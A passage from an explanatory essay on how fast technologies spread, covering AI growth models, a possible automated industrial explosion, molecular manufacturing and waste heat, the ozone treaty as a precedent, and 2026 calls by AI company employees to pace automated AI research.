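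The forty-year delay depended on the price of power, the age of the factories and the supply of cheap labour, so the delay may differ for other powerful technologies. When all three changed within a few years, electric motors' share of the power for machinery rose from half to more than three-quarters in a decade.

### Adoption across countries

Adoption has been slow on average across many technologies and countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, based on data covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. A later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and sustainable energy, and found an average of 41 years.

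Both averages include poor countries that adopted very late, so they are a poor guide to how soon the first country acts. The delay has also been getting shorter. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how fast countries that used a technology little caught up with those that used it a lot. The gap shrank by 4 per cent a year on average, which halves it in about 17 years. It shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

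Adopting a technology and using it widely are different things. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that the delay between rich and poor countries starting to use a new technology has shrunk, while the difference in how widely they use it has grown. The same distinction matters for firms, since an office where three people have a chatbot has adopted AI but may work much as it did before.

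### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will go through similar stages, each at its own speed. Narayanan's slides use programming as an example. Large language models are the new method, and a code editor built around one is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to create simple apps. The last stage, adaptation, is software tailored to each user.

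A company can release a better model overnight, but the last two stages depend on other people. A hospital that wants a diagnostic system has to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and settle who pays when the system makes a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in such safety-critical work to lag decades behind what the models can do. They also think exam and benchmark scores mostly measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic effects.

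In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, they argue that AI would not suddenly transform the economy on reaching some level of ability. That September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answered critics who pointed to the fast uptake of chatbots. Millions of people can get access to a tool on the day of its release, but they still need time to learn to use it well and build it into their work.

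If AI spreads slowly through firms, the response to any harm is also less likely to come too late. A faulty medical AI system would harm patients in a few hospitals first, and regulators could restrict it before other hospitals bought it. Liability helps too, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents will test before it expands.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the effects may be gradual at first, but that this does not show AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Electrification supports this. An economist looking at American factories in 1915 would have seen thirty years of motors and very little extra productivity, and could easily have concluded that motors did not matter much.

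### How weak links limit growth

Even a firm that adopts AI at once may gain little if AI speeds up only part of its work. Suppose a project takes ten months, with five spent thinking and five spent waiting for deliveries, permits or test results. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half months. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take five months, so faster thinking can at most double its speed. Waiting limits the gains from AI here, as making and testing samples does in materials science.

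The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to a whole economy. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. In simplified form, their production function is:

Y = Z · (Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, αᵢ is the importance of that task, and Z covers other influences on productivity. Either people or machines can do each task:

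Yᵢ = ψₖᵢ · Kᵢ + ψₗᵢ · Lᵢ

K is capital, L is labour, and each ψ (psi) is the amount of the task that one unit of capital or labour can do. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of a single task would make output unlimited. If σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit output. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. They also point to computing, which became so abundant that more of it was worth little. Chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent.

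If machines could do unlimited amounts of some tasks and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's income that now pays for those tasks. With s and σ both at one half, the formula gives 2, the same answer as for the ten-month project. With σ at 0.3 it gives only 1.35, so Jones and Tonetti assume that weak links are even more restrictive than in that example. The formula gives these results for larger and smaller shares:

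| Tasks that machines do without limit | Share of the economy | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| All work that people could do at a computer | about 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Everything except one-twentieth | 95% | 3.6 | 20 |

If σ is 0.3, unlimited machines in 95 per cent of the economy would raise output about as much as 65 years of ordinary growth at 2 per cent a year.

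These figures assume that people whose work machines take over do not move to other work. In an economy where people began by doing all the tasks, in equal numbers, and machines then took over 95 per cent of them, output would rise about 72-fold if everybody moved into the remaining 5 per cent, but only 3.6-fold if nobody moved. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the lower figure is the better guide to the first few years but may be far too low for later decades.

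### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, workers can move and automation leads to more automation. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including research tasks, and this produces more ideas.

To set the numbers, the researchers needed to know how many tasks machines had already taken over, so they had an OpenAI research tool list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. From this and official productivity data, they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Better machines mattered mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them. The researchers calculate that if firms had automated no new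 tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward twice. In one version, AI continues the past trend for the whole of private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry:

| | AI continues the past trend | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
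|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

No real economy can have infinite income, so the model stops being useful some time before 2060. By then, people are no longer a weak link in the model, and it has no other limit, such as energy, to replace them.

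The two versions differ so much because the feedback between ideas and automation has a threshold. If its strength, as measured in the model, is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. The strength is 0.95 in the first version and 2.06 in the second. Since 0.95 is so close to the threshold, a small error in that value could mean that growth keeps accelerating in the first version too, although the acceleration would be slow at first if the true value were only slightly above 1.

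The measurements are not precise enough to show which side of 1 the economy is on. If the research tool overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the calculated advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and the results have changed between versions. Agrawal and colleagues quote a version in which output is 4 per cent above its old path after twenty years and 19 per cent above it after forty.

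In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey thinks that economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because economists take weak links much more seriously. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the weak-link model but expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Human labour would then stop being the weak link, and the economy could be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think that people will still do some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. Both forecasts follow from the same equations, so deciding between them requires evidence about how soon robots can do such work.

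### What firms had done with AI by 2026

Surveys of firms mostly support the view that AI is spreading slowly. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would use it by 2031, about eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took more than thirty years to supply half the power in factories. But the survey counts a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little.

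McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profits are an imperfect measure of AI's benefits, because competition can lead firms to pass the gains to customers. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and halves its fees, their profits may not rise.

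Software is a better test, since programmers adopted AI early and produce work that researchers can count. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

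A weak link would produce this result. If writing code were 36 per cent of the work behind a release, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56 per cent, unless AI also sped up design, testing and review. The calculation is rough, because 180 per cent is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have had little value. The downloads suggest that users' time for new software is another limit.

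The figures for individual use and spending look very different. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026, roughly one person in seven, less than four years after its release. Factory owners could not have installed electric motors that fast. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Customers would be unlikely to increase their spending that quickly on something they did not use, though $40 billion is only about 0.03 per cent of world output.

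The two sets of figures are compatible if people get access to AI quickly and reorganise their work slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. They are equally compatible with the early years of a surge like the one in the 1920s. They rule out both the idea that AI had already transformed ordinary firms by late 2026 and the idea that it must spread as slowly as motors did.

### When one user is enough

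These figures are all for useful products in ordinary firms. A harmful discovery may need only one user, and the first user of a technology can be decades ahead of the average user. One factory ran machinery on electricity about a year after Edison began selling it, but most factories took more than thirty years to do so.

When many organisations could use a discovery, the first may do so long before the average one does. Suppose a thousand organisations could use it, they wait 45 years on average, and each is equally likely to start on any given day. The first will start after about 16 days on average. If only ten could use it, the first would start after about four and a half years on average. Limiting how many organisations have a dangerous capability therefore delays its first use far more than the average firm's slowness to adopt does.

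Weak links can also make an economy easier to damage. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that these links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because a chain fails when any one link breaks. He gives the example of someone using a powerful AI system to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the production function, losing software can lower output far more than adding software can raise it. With σ at 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. An attack that cut software services by half would lower output by about 3 per cent, and one that left only a tenth of them would lower it by about half, which is roughly the size of loss that Bostrom calls devastation. But the calculation assumes that nobody moves workers or equipment to repair the damage or work around it. That may be realistic for a few days, but much less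 so over the ten years that Bostrom's definition requires.

Slow adoption can even help attackers, because a remedy such as a software patch often has to reach almost everyone. A hospital that is slow to change its software is protected from badly designed AI products, but its old software also stays vulnerable.

The single-user argument is weaker when even the first user has to build something large. If a harmful process needs a factory that takes five years to build, a thousand willing builders would still need five years, unless automated production shortened construction. The argument also fails for harms that add up across many users. One refrigerator that leaks a damaging gas does almost nothing to the atmosphere. Millions of households take years to buy one, which gives scientists time to notice the problem and governments time to act.

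## Self-expanding industry and molecular manufacturing

Factories take years to build, which gives some warning of a harmful process. There would be much less warning if machines could build the factories, and then build the machines for the next ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse call very fast growth of this kind an industrial explosion. Molecular manufacturing, which would assemble products from individual molecules, is the most extreme version of the idea.

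### How factories could build factories

A firm that doubles its machines but can't hire more people gets much less than double the output, so owners stop adding machines long before they run out of materials. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this limit would disappear if AI directed the work and robots did the manual labor. Robots could then extract ore, make parts, assemble more robots, and build power plants and chip factories. The more of their output went back into this work, the faster the system would grow.

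MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example in which an automated factory can copy itself in two years. If three-quarters of the factories do so while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They also calculate that a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in under six months if it did $250,000 worth of work a year and cost $25,000 a year to run.

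The most detailed estimate comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment each one holds, to calculate how fast these industries together could reproduce themselves if robots and AI did all the work with today's methods. He finds that output would double about once a year. In an earlier post, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, he found that output would double in just over two years even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expected.

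| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories | 2.5 years | A factory takes two years to copy itself |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | The other half goes to consumers |
| Binder, all output reinvested | about 1 year | Machines do all the work with 2017 methods |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots | under 6 months | Robots' earnings all pay for more robots |

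Some people at Forethought, the research group behind *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider much faster growth. In the group's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a doubling every week. One argument is that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week.

A small difference in doubling time soon makes an enormous difference to output:

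| Time elapsed | Output if it doubles every year | Output if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 times | 4,096 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 17 million times |
| 3 years | 8 times | 69 billion times |
| 5 years | 32 times | about 1.2 billion billion times |

Monthly doubling could not last five years. If today's industry doubled every month for that long, and its energy use rose in step with output, it would need about 60,000 times the Sun's power output. As with AI research effort, the first doublings would be easy to miss. If the automated part began as a thousandth of all industry, it would match the rest after ten years if it doubled every year, or after ten months if it doubled every month.

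### Robots, mines and power lines

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. By August 2026, according to Binder, the best systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. He thinks the remaining problem is control, because people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. These examples are good evidence that machines can do skilled work under human direction, but AI still directs them badly. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest on fifty simulated household tasks, scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks.

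People would also have to build the first generation of robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that factories were making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year in early 2025. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that factories could make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged. Epoch AI also estimates that established types of robot have doubled in number every 10 to 16 months. At that pace, production would take 8 to 13 years to grow from 10,000 a year to 10 million.

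Binder's yearly doubling also applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, whereas today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services. When he models the transition, electricity and other utilities grow most slowly. With construction delays and some consumption included, their output takes four to five years to double and about two more years to double again. This growth starts only when AI and robots can do the necessary work.

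He assumes that money spent on a building is tied up for about six months on average before the building is in use, which is optimistic by present standards. The International Energy Agency found that mines opened in the 2010s had taken more than 16 years on average from discovery to production, and that new power lines often take 5 to 15 years. Surveys, permits and land disputes take up much of that time, and extra robots would do little to shorten them.

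But governments can shorten those delays if they want growth badly enough. Tesla's Shanghai factory took about ten months to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if even one country waived its permits, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and Binder makes a similar argument. That country would still need ore, chips and equipment from elsewhere, at least at first, so its suppliers could slow it down.

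Chips may be the hardest of these to replace. A reader of Binder's first post suggested that chip production could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that he had not looked into it in detail. An input that accounts for a small share of spending can still limit production. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and a table of industry spending does not show how hard that company would be to copy.

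Binder expects that having a few tasks only people can do will matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, provided nearly everybody moved to those tasks. Jones is more cautious and expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit overall production.

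No large economy has ever grown this fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, cites China, which sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year, enough to double output in about seven years, and occasionally reached 15 per cent, which would double it in about five. The review also gives a rough 40 per cent chance that some new bottleneck appears before world growth becomes ten times as fast. That estimate is based on a single earlier case. After the invention of farming, growth sped up about thirtyfold before population growth began to limit it.

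Binder's tables therefore make a good case that materials and machinery would allow very fast growth after full automation, but they don't show that full automation is near. A person who reposted his interview with Moorhouse, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), likewise wrote that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### Drexler's molecular factories

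Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. First AI directs human workers, then machines build more machines without them, and finally factories build with atomic precision. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of such atomically precise manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992).

Chemists normally mix trillions of molecules and rely on them to collide in the right way. Drexler proposed machines that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond formed only there. Tiny production lines would join molecules into small parts, and larger machines would join those into bigger ones. He calculated that a one-kilogram factory could make about a kilogram of products an hour. If it could also make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

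Such a factory would need an enormous number of these machines. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a million machines that each placed a million atoms a second would take 1.6 million years to assemble a kilogram.

Living cells prove that molecular machines can build things and copy themselves. One such machine, the ribosome, reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids into proteins, including the proteins in other ribosomes. But cells work in water, mostly with soft materials and a limited set of reactions. Drexler's most ambitious designs use stiff, diamond-like parts in a vacuum, and no organism works that way.

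### Smalley's objection

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could not work. To control a reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, and that many "fingers" would not fit. He added that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

In an exchange published in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without holding each atom separately, he argued, so other molecular machines could too. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that a machine limited to their chemistry could not make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry a machine that worked without water would use. Drexler said that mechanical positioning would guide the reactions.

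Smalley's argument about fingers doesn't apply to a machine without them, but answering his question about chemistry required experiments. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of molecular manufacturing systems, and it recommended experiments.

### Laboratory work by 2026

Researchers can already move single atoms. In 1989 physicists at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name, and in 2012 others made a transistor from a single phosphorus atom placed in silicon. These methods are precise but extremely slow. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester built a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order. It took hours to add each one, while a bacterial ribosome adds more than ten a second.

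Biologists have made more progress by starting from living cells. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a working bacterium with a synthetic genome of only 473 genes, but they had to put the genome into an existing cell, which supplied the ribosomes to make its proteins. Drexler argued in 2024 that AI's success in protein design had "unblocked" progress towards his goal of molecular manufacturing, because designed proteins could serve as parts for early molecular machines.

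The parts have improved, but by late 2026 no laboratory was known to have built a general-purpose molecular factory, let alone one that could copy itself. A sudden breakthrough would be more plausible if a working molecular machine already existed and only needed improvement.

### Grey goo

*Engines of Creation* also warned of an accident in which replicators (tiny machines that copy themselves) could live off their surroundings and consume the living world. If a replicator took a thousand seconds to make each copy, one would become 68 billion in ten hours. The fear of such an accident became known as grey goo, and the computer scientist Bill Joy made it famous in a 2000 essay.

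Drexler later changed his view of the danger. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming replicators. It could sit on a desk and depend on supplied chemicals and power, like an ordinary machine tool. Somebody would have to design a runaway replicator on purpose, which would be difficult and bring no commercial benefit. Drexler worried more about deliberate misuse, such as cheap mass production of weapons, and said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

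Even a deliberately built replicator would produce heat. In 2000 the researcher Robert Freitas calculated that replicators would need about 20 months to consume all living matter without warming the Earth by more than about 4 °C. Faster replicators would cause more warming, which would make them easier to detect.

### How growth alone could overheat the Earth

Ordinary industry also produces heat, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an extreme case in which fusion plants produce half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight it receives, so the calculation below uses half of what it absorbs.

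A planet settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much power as it absorbs, and radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 K (about −18 °C). If total heating rose by half, its new temperature would be:

T = 255 × 1.5^(1/4) ≈ 282 K

That is about 27 °C warmer, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of about 25 °C. The greenhouse effect keeps the ground warmer than 255 K. If the ground warmed in the same proportion, its average temperature would rise from 15 °C to about 46 °C, and most present farming would be impossible.

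Human energy use is very far from that level. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that it adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have released. Half the absorbed sunlight is about 119 watts per square metre, roughly 3,000 times today's figure. The time needed to get there depends almost entirely on growth:

| Growth in energy use | Enough to warm the surface by 3 °C | Half the absorbed sunlight |
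|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | about 280 years | about 400 years |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 20 years | 29 years |
| Doubling every year | 8 years | 11½ years |

These times don't account for greenhouse gases or for the oceans, which would delay the warming. They also assume that the energy comes from nuclear or fossil fuels. Balbi and Lingam explain that solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. An industry that grew this fast might also move some of its power plants and factories into space.

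Materials could slow growth well before heat did. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that enough solar power to raise energy use a hundredfold would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times all known and estimated undiscovered resources. At today's rate, mines would take almost 900 years to produce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better technology to let industry extract copper from much poorer rock, use less copper or replace it with other materials.

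Unlike carbon dioxide, waste heat doesn't build up in the air, so the extra heating would stop as soon as people shut down the power plants. The oceans would cool over the following decades, but melted ice sheets and extinct species would not come back on that timescale. The damage to farming would last as long as people kept the plants running. Each country would have a reason to keep its own plants running, because it would get all of their output but suffer only part of the warming. With energy use doubling every year, it would take only about 19 months to rise from the level that eventually warms the surface by 1 °C to the level that eventually warms it by 3 °C.

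## The ozone treaty and the 2026 proposals to slow AI

Waste heat from explosive growth is a hypothetical danger, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), an ordinary industrial product, have already threatened the atmosphere. For decades, manufacturers put them into refrigerators and spray cans without knowing that they destroy ozone. Governments limited CFCs before the worst damage occurred, so the case is a good test of the fourth step, that the response comes too late.

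### How CFCs damaged the ozone layer

Around 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, made a CFC to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. After the Second World War, companies also used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam, and production grew rapidly for thirty years.

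In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that this stability was itself the danger. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, which shields the ground from most ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

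The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996 and in poorer ones in 2010.

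*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman and colleagues, 2009) models a world without the treaty in which CFC production grows by 3 per cent a year. In that world, 17 per cent of the ozone is lost by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young and colleagues, 2021) estimates that without the treaty they would have added about 2.5 °C of warming by 2100, partly because damaged plants would have absorbed less carbon dioxide.

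Nobody has a reliable estimate of what this would have done to output per person, but the damage would have lasted. The main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years. Even with the treaty, the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level only around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

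The choice of chemical was lucky too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could have used bromine, which is far more destructive to ozone per atom, instead of chlorine. He thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

### Why the treaty worked

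A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of them, but CFCs were only about 2 per cent of its sales. DuPont opposed regulation in the 1970s but began to support international limits in 1986. A ban does much less harm to a company that has a good chance of selling the replacement.

Substitutes also existed or could soon be developed. Makers of spray cans could switch to other gases quickly, and chemical companies developed new refrigerants within a few years. Some of these substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1991 a fund paid poorer countries to switch.

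The ozone hole gave the public visible evidence, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that it did not decide the treaty talks, because scientists had not yet proved what caused it. Aircraft measurements in the autumn of 1987 established the cause, and that evidence then helped turn a 50 per cent cut into a ban.

### If CFCs had spread ten times faster

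The treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning and about 42 years after mass use of CFCs began. If CFCs had spread ten times faster while the science and diplomacy had happened on the same dates, the extra damage would depend on whether only adoption sped up or the market also kept growing faster.

The first factor is the speed of adoption. This estimate assumes that CFC use climbed for 30 years to its 1974 level and then stayed flat for 12 years until the treaty. If the climb added up to 10 years of use at the 1974 level, total use was 22 years' worth. If the climb had taken three years, it would have added up to one year's worth, and 39 years at the full level would have followed, for a total of 40.

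For faster growth, start with the warning in 1974 and compare the 3 per cent a year in Newman's model with 30 per cent:

| What speeds up tenfold | Use before the treaty at the normal pace | Use before the treaty at the faster pace | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption only, 1945–87 | 22 years' worth | 40 years' worth | 1.8 times |
| Growth of the market, 1974–87 | 16 years' worth | 98 years' worth | 6 times |

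Fast adoption alone does less harm than one might expect, because a market that fills up early then stops growing. Sustained fast growth is much worse. In Newman's model, two-thirds of the ozone is gone by the start of 2065. If use grows by 3 per cent a year from 1974, the total by then is about 460 years' worth at the 1974 rate. At 30 per cent a year, the world would reach the same total late in 1992, which is five years after the treaty rather than 78.

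By then, production would have been more than a hundred times its 1974 level, and an ordinary economy would have had no demand for that much. The second row therefore assumes something like an industrial explosion. It also assumes that nobody would have noticed earlier, although faster use would have made both CFCs and their effects easier to detect.

### Whether speed raises the total risk

Faster invention raises the total risk if people need a certain amount of time to protect themselves. If the risk is fixed, faster invention only brings it forward. For example, suppose ten discoveries would each do irreversible damage unless someone stopped them. At the normal pace, the first leaves 10 years to act, the second 20, and so on up to 100 years for the tenth. If a response takes 15 years, only the first discovery causes ruin. If everything except the response goes three times as fast, the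 first four do, because they leave between 3 and 13 years. At ten times the normal pace, all ten do, because the last leaves only 10 years.

If the response sped up just as much, the number would stay at one. In the ozone case, the treaty came just over two years after the report of the hole. Much of the rest of the 13 years went on research, which AI might shorten, although scientists also had to wait for ozone to fall far enough to measure. Political institutions are harder to speed up. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

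Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster growth can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever permanently ends civilization, a more extreme outcome than economic ruin. Their first reason is that some dangers depend on how long the world stays at a given level of technology. If a level carries a 0.1 per cent risk each year, the total risk is about 5 per cent if the world stays there for 50 years and about 2.5 per cent if it stays for 25.

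Their second reason is that richer societies will pay more for safety. In simplified form, the risk at any moment is:

δ = δ₀ · A^α · x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential output that people consume instead of giving up for safety, and δ₀ is a constant. Consumption is A times x. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, x halves, and the risk changes by a factor of 2^(α−β). The risk falls if β is larger than α, because sacrifice then reduces risk more effectively than technology raises it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they have good reason to give up some consumption for safety. Risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth brings the safe period closer.

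The result depends on safety measures working well enough, the value of extra consumption falling quickly enough as people get richer, and growth speeding up protective technology along with other technology. It also depends on governments choosing sensible policies without a long delay, which they will not do if the fourth step is correct.

The argument about time also applies only to dangers that persist from year to year, such as nuclear war. If progress goes ten times as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the total risk over the same amount of progress falls to a tenth. If the yearly risk becomes ten times as high, as it would if each new invention brought its own danger, the total stays the same. If the yearly risk becomes fifty times as high because responses to new dangers can't keep up, the total is five times as large.

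### Stopping before the invention

Scientists sometimes respond to a danger before anybody has created it, which avoids the race. In December 2024, 38 researchers wrote in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they would be safe. Their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, came with a technical report of about 300 pages.

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. The researchers feared it could spread through people, animals and plants, and that nobody could remove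 it from the environment.

The scientists who warned about mirror cells estimated that making one would take at least another decade. Some had been interested in making one themselves, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her work towards it. In 2025 scientists held further meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Researchers still disagree about which work to restrict. Mirror-image molecules that can't reproduce may make useful drugs, and the scientists who gave the warning did not want to stop research on them.

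This restraint required little sacrifice, because no company was selling mirror bacteria and only a few laboratories had any of the necessary skills. It also remains untested, because nobody can make the bacteria yet. AI might shorten the decade that the researchers thought they had before that became possible.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

AI companies are in a much harder position than those biologists because they already sell the product they worry about. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The letter argues that companies and countries face too much competitive pressure to slow down alone and lack the means to coordinate a slowdown.

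The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Another signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Altman also said the industry might have to slow down so that society could "harden around these new capability levels".

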